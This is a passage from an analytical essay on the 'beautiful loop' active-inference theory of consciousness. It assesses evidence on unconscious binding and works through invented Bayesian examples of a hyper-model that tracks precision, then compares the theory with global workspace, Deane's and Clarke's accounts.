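If the brain can bind signals that a person isn't aware of, winning a competition isn't enough for awareness. Most experiments on this question use continuous flash suppression, in which constantly changing patterns shown to one eye keep an image shown to the other eye invisible for much longer than ordinary binocular rivalry would. According to *Feature-based interaction between masks and target in continuous flash suppression*, researchers have reported that simple features of a hidden image still group together when they lie close to each other or continue the same line.

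Delong, Aller and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Flashes Alter Perceived Sound Location*, tested a situation much like the flash-and-sound example, with 41 people in one experiment and 28 in another. On most trials, a disc flashed to one eye for 50 milliseconds, 3 degrees to the left or right of centre, while the other eye saw moving patterns. A burst of noise played at the same moment from the left, centre or right. People reported where the sound was, how clearly they had seen the flash on a four-point scale, and whether the flash was above or below the middle. The researchers set the brightness so that people would miss the flash on about 60% of trials.

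Invisible flashes shifted where people heard the sound towards the flash, though less strongly than visible flashes did. In the first experiment, the researchers adjusted the brightness throughout, so slightly brighter flashes could have produced the effect. In the second, they held the brightness constant during the main trials and still found the effect. It also appeared in people who did no better than chance at saying whether an unseen flash was high or low.

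That last result is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers warn that a group selected for scoring at chance will include some people who were merely unlucky and would do better if tested again. The high and low positions were also only 2.4 degrees apart, while the left and right positions were 6 degrees apart, so someone could fail the harder high-low judgement and still have some usable impression of left and right. The researchers kept the two judgements separate to stop one answer biasing the other, and they cite evidence that people locate things equally well vertically and horizontally, but neither point removes the difference in distance.

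The evidence for binding by meaning is weaker. Faivre, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes*, describe two behavioural studies which suggested that people connect an object with its surroundings even when they see neither, and two failed attempts to replicate the findings. To look for the effect in the brain, they scanned eighteen people while showing them pictures for 33 milliseconds at a time, three times per trial. Some scenes made sense, such as a man drinking from a bottle, and others didn't, such as a man drinking from a flashlight.

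Faivre and colleagues made the scenes visible or invisible by changing the gap between the picture and the scrambled images around it, using either 17 milliseconds or 50 to 200. When people could see the scenes, several brain areas, including parts of the temporal and prefrontal cortex, responded differently to sensible and odd scenes. When they couldn't, the researchers found no difference. They say this could mean that the brain didn't process whether the unseen scenes made sense, or that their method couldn't detect this processing. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the study had only 18 people and masking had already weakened the signal.

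The studies make it likely that some binding occurs without awareness, at least for position and simple visual grouping. Delong and colleagues mention that visible lip movements change which speech sound people hear but hidden ones don't, so binding without awareness may work for simple spatial information but not for richer content.

Laukkonen and his co-authors could reply that features can be bound locally without entering the global reality model. Two edges can join into a contour, or a flash can shift a sound, in a small part of the hierarchy whose result never competes for a place in that model. This reply fits the pattern of results quite well, but the unseen flash is a difficult case because it changed where people heard a sound. Information from the flash reached the reality model although the flash wasn't experienced. Laukkonen's team would have to say that the sound's position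 entered the model already shifted, while the flash stayed outside.

The reply also requires a way to identify the global model without asking what the person experiences. Otherwise "global" will just mean "conscious", the same problem as with "phenomenal" in the first condition. One option is to test how far the information spreads. After an unseen flash has shifted where people hear a sound, researchers could check whether the flash also changes where people expect the next sound, what they remember, or which of several unfamiliar actions they choose. If the flash changed all of these and people still didn't see it, the reply would fail.

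### Competition for the global workspace

Global workspace theory already includes a competition for consciousness. Bernard Baars compares the mind to a theatre with an audience of specialists in the dark, who work on vision, memory, language and so on. Representations compete for a small lit stage, and whatever reaches it becomes conscious by being broadcast to the whole audience. Chandaria and colleagues call the competition to enter the world model "analogous" to this one. Combining competition with binding is not new either. In the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory, as Closer to Truth describes it, a bound representation contributes to consciousness only if it is active enough and beats its alternatives.

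The second condition adds an explicit account of which inference wins. In the theatre image, a representation could reach the stage because its signal was strong. Under Bayesian binding, it has to be probable given the evidence and the rest of the model, so a strong signal can lose to a weaker one that fits better. This is an improvement because researchers can calculate the winner in advance, as in the flash-and-sound example. But a supporter of the workspace theory could adopt the same scoring rule without changing the rest of the theory.

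The existing evidence doesn't clearly favour either theory. According to Delong and colleagues, the workspace theory implies that signals outside awareness should stay mostly within their own sensory system, so an unseen flash that shifts where people hear a sound counts somewhat against it. This effect also counts against any version of the beautiful loop theory in which binding is enough for awareness. Whyte and Smith's model reproduces the sudden, widespread activity that workspace theorists regard as the mark of conscious access using only active inference, so finding that activity in the brain can't decide between the theories.

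Chandaria and colleagues suggest combining the two in sequence. Inferences first compete to be bound into the world model. The winners, once sufficiently amplified, enter the workspace, which broadcasts them throughout the system and back into the hierarchy that produced them. In this sketch, content that has won the competition still has to be shared before the person is aware of it. This sharing corresponds to the beautiful loop theory's third condition, while the second condition covers only the competition in workspace theory.

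## The third condition: a hyper-model that tracks precision everywhere

Epistemic depth, the theory's third condition, concerns how an inference that wins a place in the reality model then reaches the rest of the system. Chandaria and colleagues draw this stage as a large arrow running from the finished world model back into the hierarchy that produced it, so the output of inference becomes an input to inference. They compare this to hearing one's own voice and to microphone feedback. In their summary of the theory, awareness may begin when there is "sufficient global recursion", but they don't give a way to measure how much is sufficient.

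The hyper-model formalizes that arrow. In the published abstract, Laukkonen and colleagues write that its hidden states "encode and control the overall structure and weighting rules for all layers of inference". In the *Asterisk* interview, Laukkonen describes it as an extra layer, or an extra parameter, that tracks every precision weighting and how the levels relate to each other. He says this lets the system track its own model of reality. He also concedes that the loop is hard to formalize and that the work will need many more people.

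Taken together, these descriptions suggest a cycle of four steps:

1. Each layer of inference forms a belief about the causes of its input. An error remains wherever its prediction missed.
2. The layers share their beliefs and errors with one another and with the hyper-model.
3. The hyper-model infers from the errors how reliable each layer currently is.
4. Its estimate resets the weights in every layer. The layers then form new beliefs and leave new errors, and the cycle starts again.

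### What the loop should carry

Microphone feedback illustrates how such a loop can fail better than how it should work. A microphone squeals because the amplifier keeps boosting a sound it has already boosted. A Bayesian system has the same problem if it treats its own conclusions as new evidence. In the thermometer example, the system ended with an estimate of 24.5 degrees and a precision of 4. If it fed that estimate back as another reading, the mean would not change, but the precision would double to 8. After five rounds the precision would be 128, although no new information had arrived.

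Standard message-passing schemes avoid this by excluding from each message whatever its recipient contributed. A system can therefore share its beliefs widely, but it can't learn more about the temperature from its own estimate.

If a layer's errors are larger than its assumed precision would predict, the layer is probably less reliable than the system assumed. The errors therefore give the system information about itself without counting any evidence about the world twice. This is a good reason to formalize the loop through precision instead of sending the whole reality model round again, which the early preprint's wording implied.

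### Fog, worked through

A minimal hyper-model needs only one hidden state. The example below uses standard Bayesian arithmetic and invented numbers. The hidden state, Φ, is either "clear" or "fog", and the two are equally likely at first. "Fog" stands for anything that makes all the senses unreliable together, such as drowsiness or a fever. The model has three layers, one each for sight, hearing and touch.

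In general, Φ would give a probability distribution over each layer's precision, p(precision | Φ). To keep the arithmetic short, every layer here has a precision of exactly 4 when Φ is clear and 0.25 when it is fog. The probability density of an error e is then

p(e | Φ) = √(λ/2π) × exp(−λe²/2)

where λ is the precision that goes with that value of Φ. Sight and hearing each make an error of 1.0. Touch supplies no data.

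| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of each layer | 4 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of its errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Density of one error of 1.0 | 0.108 | 0.176 |
| Probability after the error in sight | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Probability after the errors in sight and hearing | 0.27 | 0.73 |

An error of 1.0 is rather large for clear conditions and quite ordinary in fog, so each one favours fog by about 1.6 to 1. (Errors smaller than about 0.86 would favour clear.)

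The errors also lower the hyper-model's precision estimate for touch, even though nothing has happened to touch itself, because the same hidden state governs all three senses. Before any errors, touch had an expected precision of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 2.13. Afterwards it is 1.28. If the system then combines a touch reading with a prior that has a precision of 1, the belief moves 56% of the way to the reading instead of 68%.

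A hyper-model is global, in the theory's most useful sense, only if evidence from one layer can change the weight of another. Suppose each sense had its own Φ. The errors would lower the expected precision of sight and hearing to 1.68 each, and touch would stay at 2.13. That system would track the precision of every layer, but its three local trackers would share nothing, much like the separate models of the dog and the bark.

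Global tracking can also be a mistake. If someone has blocked ears, an error of 1.0 in hearing alone lowers the expected precision of touch to 1.68, although there is nothing wrong with touch. A small error of 0.2 in sight could correct this by lowering the probability of fog to 0.31 and raising the expected precision of touch to 2.86. But the system would then trust hearing more too, which is wrong when the ears are blocked. A practical hyper-model would need causes that affect a single layer as well as causes that affect them all.

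So far, the example has gone round the loop only once. Suppose the errors of 1.0 are what remained after sight and hearing revised their estimates, with each reading weighted by the starting precision of 2.13 and each prior by a precision of 1. The readings must then have been about 3.1 units from the original predictions. With the new precision of 1.28, each estimate moves less far towards its reading, which leaves an error of 1.37. Repeating the calculation with these larger errors gives a probability of fog of 0.99.

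An exact calculation from the same readings also gives 0.99, so the second round improved the estimate. A third round overshoots to near certainty because this simple loop doesn't account for how much its own weights contributed to the errors. A hyper-model that controls what it measures has to correct for its own influence.

The example leaves out the "overall structure" of inference, which, according to the abstract, the hyper-model encodes along with the weights. In the ventriloquism calculation, the prior probability that a flash and a sound share a source is part of this structure. A hyper-model could raise that probability at a puppet show and lower it in a crowded street, which would change what the system binds together as well as what it trusts. This would connect epistemic depth directly to Bayesian binding.

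It is also unclear what the hyper-model's states are. The fog estimate is a belief about how reliable the senses are. But the abstract and Chandaria and colleagues both describe the hyper-model in terms of global "preferences" for precision, and in active inference a preference is for outcomes the system acts to bring about. On that reading, the hyper-model also controls how the system distributes attention, which fits the abstract's reference to "epistemic agency". The two roles can conflict, since a system that strongly prefers to rely on sight might keep doing so in fog.

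### Precision as something to infer

The idea that a brain has to work out its own precisions is much older than the theory. Rorot explains that precisions aren't given in the data and that they vary between senses and situations, so the system has to infer them, which also makes them open to control. Rorot supports this with the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, according to which anything that regulates a system well must model it. A brain that manages precision must therefore represent it, either as explicit expectations or in the settings of its generative model.

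There is also more than one kind of precision to infer. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* (2017) separates uncertainty about how the world will change from uncertainty about what an observation reveals. A large error could mean that the senses are noisy, in which case the system should keep its prior, or that the world has changed, in which case it should let the prior go. The fog example covers only noise. Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues had already modelled change in the world in *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (2014). In their model, higher levels estimate how volatile the quantities below them are, and so how quickly beliefs about them should change.

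None of this requires a single hyper-model. Rorot treats the precision of predictions and the precision of errors as independent quantities that the brain must track separately, and cites work linking different kinds of precision to different neurotransmitter systems. That looks more like several trackers than one. The beautiful loop theory claims that a shared layer also sits above these trackers, but the older work on precision gives little direct support for this.

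Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, connected precision to introspection. People usually see through their perceptions to the world, and philosophers call such perceptions transparent. A perception becomes opaque when the person notices it as a perception, for instance when they realize that a blur is in their eyes and not in the room. Limanowski and Friston propose that this change depends on expected precision, and that introspective attention is a way of deploying that precision.

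### The 2021 model of meta-awareness

The closest forerunner of the hyper-model is a simulation of a wandering mind. In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (2021), Sandved-Smith, Hesp, Friston and colleagues set out to model meta-awareness, the ability to notice explicitly what one is currently conscious of.

Their model has three levels. The lowest perceives an object. The middle level uses the precision of that perception as evidence to infer whether the agent is focused or distracted. The agent can act on this inference by choosing to refocus, much as it would choose a bodily movement. The researchers call this mental action. The top level represents meta-awareness, which sets how much precision the middle level gives to the evidence about the agent's attention.

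In the simulated task, the agent had to keep attending to the object. *Recognizing Mind Wandering* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) summarizes the simulation as including focus, unrecognized distraction, recognition and refocusing. The main result was that higher meta-awareness reduced the periods in which the agent was distracted without knowing it. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (Sandved-Smith, 2025) restates this result.

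Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to being distracted, then receives an internal signal that has a probability of 0.8 if it is distracted and 0.2 if it is focused, a ratio of 4. Models of this type raise that ratio to the power of the precision. At a precision of 2 the ratio becomes 16, and one signal brings the probability of distraction to 0.64. At a precision of 1 the agent needs two such signals to reach 0.64, and at 0.5 it needs four. If it refocuses as soon as distraction is more likely than not, it will stay distracted longer when meta-awareness is low.

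The 2021 model already has much of what the hyper-model requires, because a higher level infers a lower level's precision and acts to change it. The main difference is that the 2021 model tracks the precision of only one mapping, from perceptual states to observations, while the hyper-model is supposed to cover all of them.

Epistemic depth must differ from meta-awareness, because someone lost in a daydream has low meta-awareness and still has vivid experiences. If the loop required the agent to recognize its own state of attention, the theory would imply that daydreamers aren't aware of anything until they notice they are daydreaming.

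Kavi and colleagues make this separation explicit in a model of meditation on the breath. Thoughts and sensations compete for a workspace, while a separate monitor tracks whether attention is still on the breath. In their simulations, a distraction could hold the workspace for long intervals without being recognized. Recognition could also begin while the distraction was still present, and attention could return to the breath without any recognition. They specified the overall cycle of focus and wandering in advance, and they say the model is about access and meta-awareness, not about why there is something it is like to be a system. Still, it illustrates how content can be available to a system that isn't tracking where its attention has gone.

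Laukkonen and his co-authors therefore need the hyper-model to keep running during a daydream, below the level at which a person notices that their mind has wandered. That is consistent with "all layers of inference", because the precision of sight, hearing and memory still needs managing during a daydream. This requirement also means that the 2021 simulation is better evidence that a hyper-model can work than that it explains awareness.

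### Three grades of tracking

The word "tracks" could describe quite different systems, and the theory's third condition is much easier to meet on some readings than on others.

The least demanding arrangement is preset precision, in which the system weights its layers but nothing it observes changes the weights. A security camera that gives its image less weight after 8 p.m., even on a bright summer evening, would qualify. Researchers can produce interesting behaviour this way, and *Awareness of being* sets a parameter of this kind by hand. But the system has no information about whether its weights are right.

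In a closed loop, errors change the weights, which then affect later errors. *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (2025) gives a simple example. Its neural network learned to predict sequences built from four repeating patterns, and a single parameter set the balance between prior beliefs and sensory input. When the average recent error neared a minimum threshold, the parameter was likely to switch to a high value, which favoured prior beliefs. When the error neared a maximum, the parameter was likely to switch to a low value, and sensory input dominated again. The network therefore moved between something like focus and something like mind-wandering without anyone changing the setting. Unlike the fog example, it relied on a switching rule and did not form a probability distribution over its own reliability.

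Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, give stricter definitions. A system has metacognition in their sense if some of its internal states encode beliefs about the beliefs that other internal states encode. For example, if a belief about the world has a mean and a precision, the higher-level belief is a probability distribution over both.

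They call metacognition passive if the higher level can influence the lower one only through the boundary both levels share with the outside world. Their example is someone who suddenly can't taste coffee, is surprised by this, and acts on it. Metacognition is active if the higher level can directly change the lower level's parameters, such as its precision. They also distinguish systems with beliefs about all the parameters of their beliefs about the world from systems with beliefs about only some of them. In these terms, the hyper-model should be active and cover all the parameters. They would expect active metacognition in a brain to involve groups of neurons that drive neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how other neurons respond.

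The most demanding arrangement is a hyper-model that also tracks its own precision. The system in the fog example doesn't do this, because it never estimates how reliably errors indicate fog. Suppose it has learned from past cases that its fog estimate is informative only half the time and is otherwise no better than the original even odds. The probability of fog should then be 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.61, and the expected precision of touch should fall only to 1.70. To count as self-tracking, the system must keep updating the figure of one half from experience. If an engineer sets that figure permanently, the system has a closed loop with an added preset precision.

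Self-tracking leads to a regress, because the system could also estimate how reliable its estimate of one half is, then how reliable that second estimate is, and so on. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that the regress must stop, because each extra level adds complexity and is worth having only if it improves predictions enough to justify that complexity. They conjecture that there is always an innermost level, the "cognitive core", which holds beliefs about the other levels but is never itself the object of a belief.

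If that is right, no hyper-model arranged as a stack of levels can track every precision, because its own top level goes untracked. The idea also fits awkwardly with the claim that the world model knows itself "non-locally", since the core is a particular part of the system. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa offer a partial answer. The beliefs held at the core cover the outside world and all the levels beneath it, so a system with many levels can still have one overall belief. Sandved-Smith adds that this overall belief doesn't need a separate inner observer.

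Sandved-Smith's 2025 paper also connects these ideas to the beautiful loop by name, citing the early preprint. It describes three sources of reflexivity, the way awareness seems to be aware of itself, and these correspond fairly well to the different things the loop might be. The first is the ordinary exchange of messages between levels. The second is that the precisions that shape perception become evidence for further inference. The third is self-tracking, in which the system infers the state of its own meta-awareness. The paper extends precision tracking to preferences, plans and expectations about change. It outlines a simulation of all this but reports no simulation results.

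### Which grade the theory requires

The theory needs at least a closed loop, not preset precision. The abstract's phrase "encode and control" can't establish this, because a fixed schedule can also encode and control a set of weights. The stronger evidence is the abstract's mention of hidden states, which a system in active inference has to infer, and of recurrent sharing of beliefs. Laukkonen also says in the interview that the hyper-model "tracks" the weightings, and a system can't track something that its observations never affect. The phrase "all layers" means that the loop has to be global, as in the fog example.

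Whether the theory also requires the hyper-model to track itself is less clear. Laukkonen describes the hyper-model as a layer that is added to the stack and tracks the stack's structure. If the new layer belongs to the stack, it should track itself. The claim that the world model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists also suggests self-tracking, although whether any amount of tracking amounts to knowing is a separate question. But Laukkonen also describes the hyper-model as "a parameter", which suggests something much simpler, and the abstract does not mention the hyper-model's own precision.

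Sandved-Smith's account gives a reason to prefer the weaker requirement. In that account, a system is already aware of its experience before it begins to infer its own meta-awareness, and the inference lets it recognize that existing awareness. The reports behind the account come mostly from experienced meditators describing an unusual state. If ordinary awareness needed self-tracking, the theory would have to explain why everyone who is awake has a capacity that Sandved-Smith uses to model a rare experience.

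The fairest reading of the third condition is therefore that it requires a global closed loop, though a stronger version might also require self-tracking. Such a loop isn't hard to build. The fog example, with three senses and one hidden state, meets the requirement once its estimate feeds back into the weights, and a programmer could write it in a few dozen lines.

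## From tracking precision to knowing that one knows

Laukkonen and his co-authors claim much more for the hyper-model than well-chosen weights. Because of the recursive loop, Laukkonen and colleagues write, "the world model contains the knowledge that it exists". The abstract makes this move in one sentence. Spelled out, the argument needs at least five steps, and the mathematics supports the early ones much better than the late ones:

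1. The system infers the precision of its own processing in every layer. (Mathematics: active inference already treats precision as something to infer.)
2. The system therefore has beliefs about its own beliefs. (Mathematics, if "belief" means a probability distribution.)
3. It shares these beliefs throughout the hierarchy, so they become part of the reality model. (Partly mathematics: the equations allow it, but someone has to decide what counts as the reality model.)
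4. A reality model that includes beliefs about its own workings contains the knowledge that it exists. (Interpretation.)
5. A system whose reality model contains this knowledge is aware. (Interpretation.)

Laukkonen calls the three conditions necessary. This requires only the converse of the last step, that there is no awareness without this knowledge. But he also wants the loop to explain why people have a sense of knowing their reality model, and for that the loop has to lead to awareness, at least when the other two conditions hold.

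### What the mathematics supports

The step from tracking precision to having beliefs about beliefs is secure. In *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) show that the construction can be repeated to give beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, and conclude that such metacognition must influence behaviour. These results do not refer to awareness, and they depend on the assumption that the beliefs belong to the system and aren't just the modeller's way of describing it. Ma and Kanai question whether the same assumption holds for the beautiful loop theory.

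Sandved-Smith gives the best account of how beliefs about precision could lead to something like self-knowledge. The account starts from philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of an epistemic space, which contains everything a system could know or experience. Sandved-Smith treats each belief the system could form as a point in such a space, with the parameters of the generative model as its dimensions. In the thermometer example, swapping the two precisions was enough to move the system to a different point. A system that models its own precisions therefore has a rough map of the beliefs it could hold, including the one it holds now.

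The system can therefore reasonably be said to model its own capacity to know. But Sandved-Smith assumes from the start that posterior beliefs can stand for experience, and describes the claims as pragmatic rather than metaphysical. The map is useful for describing an aware system's experience, but it can't show that a system with such a map is aware.

### Field-evidencing

The theory's term "field-evidencing" adapts an older one, self-evidencing. The evidence for a system's model is the probability that the model assigns to what the system observes. A system that lowers its free energy raises a lower bound on this evidence. When the thermometer's free energy fell from 54 to 13.5, the bound rose by 40.5 natural log units. Researchers in this tradition say that an organism that keeps its body within livable limits gathers evidence for its own existence.

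The thermometer has no variable for whether it exists, though. It accumulates evidence for its model but has no beliefs about that model. Field-evidencing has to involve more than that, and in the theory the reality model continuously gathers evidence of its own knowing.

It is hard to see what this evidence could be if the knowledge is simply "I exist". Suppose a system gave its own existence a probability of 0.5. It could receive no observations if it didn't exist, so a single observation would raise the probability to 1. The probability would then stay at 1, so later observations could add no evidence. Sandved-Smith sees an advantage in this constancy. A system that attends to the space in which any experience would occur models something that is always present, so its predictions are almost perfect and its free energy is very low. But a programmer could give any program the same certainty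 by storing the probability of its existence as 1.

Field-evidencing makes more sense if the system is estimating how well it currently knows. *Awareness of being* describes epistemic depth partly as the "clarity or intensity of knowing itself". This can rise and fall, so evidence can bear on it. Metzinger made a related proposal in *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), which draws on sixteen case studies of "pure awareness", an extremely simple form of experience that some meditators report. He suggests that they are experiencing the brain's Bayesian estimate of its own tonic alertness, its general level of wakefulness. On this reading, the loop would carry something closer to "awake and taking things in" than to "I exist".

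### Knowing without a self

The fog example helps explain "non-local" knowing. That system has variables for what each sense detects and one for how reliable the senses are, but none for who is sensing. Its reliability estimate affects every layer without describing any particular entity. A self-model, by contrast, represents one thing among others, with a body and a past.

Sandved-Smith makes the same distinction in modelling meditation. People sometimes experience meta-awareness as something "I" am doing and sometimes don't, which Sandved-Smith attributes to how far the model includes a variable for the self as a cause. The mathematics therefore supports the theory's claim that a system can track its own processing without representing itself as a subject.

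Their other reason comes from reports of experience. *Pure awareness, entropy, and the foundation of perception* (Mago, Chandaria and colleagues, 2026), which Laukkonen co-authored, proposes that pure awareness occurs when precision shifts towards the lowest levels of the hierarchy. Concepts fade, but epistemic depth maintains awareness of the quiet field that remains. If awareness required a concept of oneself, it should fade along with the concepts.

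Friston's position seems to have changed. In a 2018 paper, he wrote that self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness. This is compatible with his later position only if by "self-consciousness" he meant much less than awareness of oneself as a particular subject.

### Two meanings of "knowledge"

The argument is weakest where it moves from a system's beliefs about precision to its knowledge that it exists. An estimate that sight has a precision of 1.28 is about sight. It presupposes a system that sees, but a system can presuppose something without representing it. For example, a bathroom scale works only if there is gravity, but it contains no belief about gravity.

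Laukkonen answers that the feedback makes the reality model contain itself, and Chandaria and colleagues answer that the system both generates its world model and knows it. This helps if "know" means that the system has information about its model and can use it. In that sense, the hyper-model would know a good deal about the reality model, including which parts to trust.

Knowing in that sense doesn't imply awareness, however. A car's computer has usable information about which of its sensors are faulty, but few people would infer that it is aware. If "knowing" instead means the felt knowing that Laukkonen describes as "I know that I know", awareness does follow, but only because the premise already includes it. The argument appears valid because "knowing" changes meaning between its last two steps. Repairing it would require a reason to think that information about one's own model is felt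 once it is shared widely enough.

Most of the support currently comes from introspection, and Laukkonen himself gives a reason to be careful with it. His team has produced false insights in half a dozen experiments. When researchers trigger a feeling of insight while presenting unrelated information, people may come to believe that information. He concludes that even the most profound experiences of truth are shaped by prediction and could be wrong. The impression that awareness knows itself may also be a fallible inference. It would still need explaining, but the explanation might be about why people have the impression rather than what awareness is.

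### The small-program objection

A small program can meet the third condition on its fairest reading, but few people would call it aware. *Awareness of being* describes a more elaborate example than the fog one, a simulated agent, run by a neural network, that moves around a square looking for food. The agent learns for itself how noisy its senses are, including how the noise grows when its energy is too low or too high. The researchers don't claim that the agent has epistemic depth. They suggest that epistemic depth might require a further level directed at the parameter they set by hand, and they call even that connection speculative.

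Laukkonen and his co-authors can fairly reply that the conditions work jointly, and that the fog program has no unified world model and no interpretations competing to enter one. But a programmer could extend the fog program with the dog table, which would supply a joint distribution, and the flash-and-sound calculation, which would supply a competition. The fog estimate could then set the weights for both. The program would still be short and would meet simple versions of all three conditions.

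The better reply is that the program models almost nothing. In Chandaria and colleagues' description, a person's loop covers everything from concrete sensations to a self that extends through time, while the program's loop covers only a dog, a noise and some fog. Perhaps a loop matters only when the model it covers is rich enough.

Pure awareness makes this reply harder to use, because Mago and Laukkonen themselves hold that awareness remains when its content is nearly gone. They could distinguish what a model currently represents from what it can represent. A meditator with a quiet mind still has a vast generative model and will use it for ordinary tasks after the session. That distinction preserves the reply, but it makes the model's capacity a further condition for awareness, and the theory doesn't say how much capacity is enough or why unused capacity should affect what someone experiences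 now.

The authors could also accept that the program is very slightly aware. That would be consistent, but awkward for Chandaria and Laukkonen, who helped develop a method for estimating the probability that a system is conscious. The team checked the method by seeing whether it gave sensible results for a human and a thermostat. A thermostat has no hyper-model, so the check doesn't settle whether the program is aware, but it does show that Chandaria and Laukkonen give some weight to ordinary judgements about simple devices.

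### A ladder or a loop

Self-knowledge raises the same threat of regress as self-tracking, since a system that knows its reality model through a hyper-model seems to need another model to know the hyper-model. Higher-order theories of consciousness face the same problem, because they hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. If that representation must also be conscious, the levels never end, and if it needn't be, critics ask how an unconscious representation could make another state conscious.

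The authors' answer is to replace the ladder with a loop. Suppose the hyper-model's rating of the senses, a, depends partly on its rating of itself, b, and the other way round:

a = 0.2 + 0.6b  
b = 0.3 + 0.5a

In this invented example, if both ratings start at zero and the system keeps recalculating them, they settle at about 0.54 and 0.57. Each rating takes the other into account, and the system needs no third rating to oversee them, so circular dependence doesn't require infinitely many levels.

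A loop still can't give the system a complete model of itself. Sandved-Smith explains that a system changes whenever it learns something about itself, so there is always something new to learn. This fits the untracked "cognitive core" that Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe. But the theory doesn't need a complete self-model. People are aware without knowing most of what their brains are doing, and a rough summary of the reality model could be enough.

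The loop deals well with the worry about endless levels, but it does less to answer the critics' other question, of how unaware parts add up to an aware whole. Two thermostats in adjoining rooms also settle into a stable pattern in which each depends on the other, and nobody thinks this makes the rooms aware. The theory therefore needs the further claim that this loop is about the system's own knowing, which brings back the two meanings of "knowledge".

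### A complete loop without experience

Even if a system had everything the theory requires, including a rich model and a hyper-model that tracked itself, it would still seem possible to describe all of this without mentioning experience. This raises what philosophers call the hard problem, the question of why any physical or computational process should come with experience.

The most defensible response is to leave the hard problem alone. Chandaria and colleagues separate it from what they call the mapping problem, the question of which kinds of organization go with which experiences. Researchers can work on the mapping while disagreeing about what consciousness ultimately is, as long as they accept that a mapping exists. The opening question of the *A beautiful loop* abstract, "Can active inference model consciousness?", fits this modest aim, because a model of consciousness can be very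 good without being conscious itself.

But this response turns the step from self-knowledge to awareness into a hypothesis that the two occur together, which only evidence can support. The theory could then drop the phrase "knowledge that it exists" and predict only that awareness accompanies a global precision loop. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open the question Laukkonen set out to answer, which is why there is something it is like to experience a coherent reality.

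The loop might also explain reports of experience, which are different from experience itself. Chandaria and colleagues summarize attention schema theory, which holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and describes the contents as awareness. A system with a hyper-model could likewise consult it and report that it knows its world. Supporters of attention schema theory think nothing further needs explaining. Anyone who disagrees will want to know why the hyper-model produces experience as well as reports of it.

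### Deane's self-model

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, also bases a theory of consciousness on precision, but starts from an organism's needs. An animal has to keep its temperature, energy and other essentials within limits, often by acting before anything goes wrong. To do this well, it estimates how far it can trust its own plans. Deane calls this estimate "subjective valuation" and argues that it underlies all experience.

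In this account, feelings signal how well the organism is doing. Someone practising a difficult piano piece expects to improve at a certain rate. If errors fall more slowly than expected, the person feels bad, loses confidence in the current plan and may switch to something more achievable. The organism makes similar estimates at every timescale, from correcting a finger movement to a general sense of being able to cope. Incoming information matters "for me" because it changes how much confidence the organism should have in its actions.

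This gives Deane a better answer to the fog program than the beautiful loop theory has, because the program has nothing at stake when fog makes its estimates worse. The advantage is limited, since an engineer can give a program needs too. The agent in *Awareness of being* already has an energy level to maintain.

The two theories disagree about which systems are aware. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and searches at random when hungry, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane thinks the worm is unlikely to be conscious because it shows no sign of using a model to anticipate the future and pursue goals. Under the beautiful loop theory, the answer would depend on whether the worm has a unified model and tracks precision across it. A weather-forecasting program with a rich model and a global hyper-model would distinguish the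 theories more clearly. It could meet all three of Laukkonen's conditions without having any needs, so Deane's account would rule it out.

They also differ on experiences without a self. Deane discusses people who took the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, one of whom reported, "There was no me." In Deane's explanation, the drug loosens high-level expectations, and the results of actions become so unpredictable that the system stops representing itself as in control. Strong feeling remains, either bliss or terror. Deane takes this as evidence that valuation is the most basic part of experience and regards such states as only partly selfless.

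Deane's account therefore predicts that every experience feels good or bad to some degree, while the loop could in principle support an entirely neutral one. Reports of pure awareness seem like a good test. Sandved-Smith models the calm in these reports as a flattening of preferences, which would leave little for the system to evaluate. But Deane explains meditative calm as a gain in control over one's own preferences, which is itself a favourable valuation. If bliss, terror and calm all count as valuations, it is hard to say which report would count against the account. The best candidate would be a clear case of vivid experience with no feeling tone.

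### Starting from awareness

In *The Awareness-First Theory*, Clarke (2026) argues that inference can't produce awareness, because the mathematics of active inference describes structure and behaviour and contains nothing that implies experience, and adding more loops only adds more structure. He proposes instead to start from awareness, since every observation and theory already occurs within it, and to treat inference as the way an organism keeps its experience coherent.

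He writes this as a principle, δA = 0, where A stands for the whole field in which things appear. The equation means that this field stays unified, continuous and available as its contents change. He regards free-energy minimization and the laws of physics as partial views, or projections, of this principle. He illustrates this with a point moving round a circle. Its horizontal and vertical positions keep changing while its distance from the centre stays at 1, and neither position alone shows that constant distance.

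The illustration shows that a partial description can leave out something constant, but not that awareness is related to physics in this way. Clarke leaves the mathematical definition of A to future work. His philosophical argument has a similar gap. Anyone who denies being aware seems to refute themselves, but this establishes only that the person is aware, not that physical processes happen within awareness or that awareness has no causes.

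Clarke says the principle can't be falsified, but he derives predictions from it. Experience should sometimes stay coherent while inference gets worse, as in dreams, psychedelic states and some kinds of meditation. Patients' recovery should follow the coherence of their experience more closely than the accuracy of their inferences. Neither prediction separates his theory cleanly from the beautiful loop. For example, a dreamer has inaccurate beliefs about the bedroom, but the dreamer's reality model and hyper-model could both be running normally.

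A better test would look for coherent experience when the loop has failed. If people had vivid, unified experiences while their brains had stopped sharing precision estimates between layers, that would be strong evidence against the beautiful loop theory but not against Clarke's. If awareness always disappeared when the loop failed, that would favour Laukkonen and his co-authors, although Clarke could still say that the loop maintains coherent experience without generating awareness. The test would require a way to detect the loop in a living brain without relying on the person's reports.

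## Brain recordings and simulations that bear on the loop

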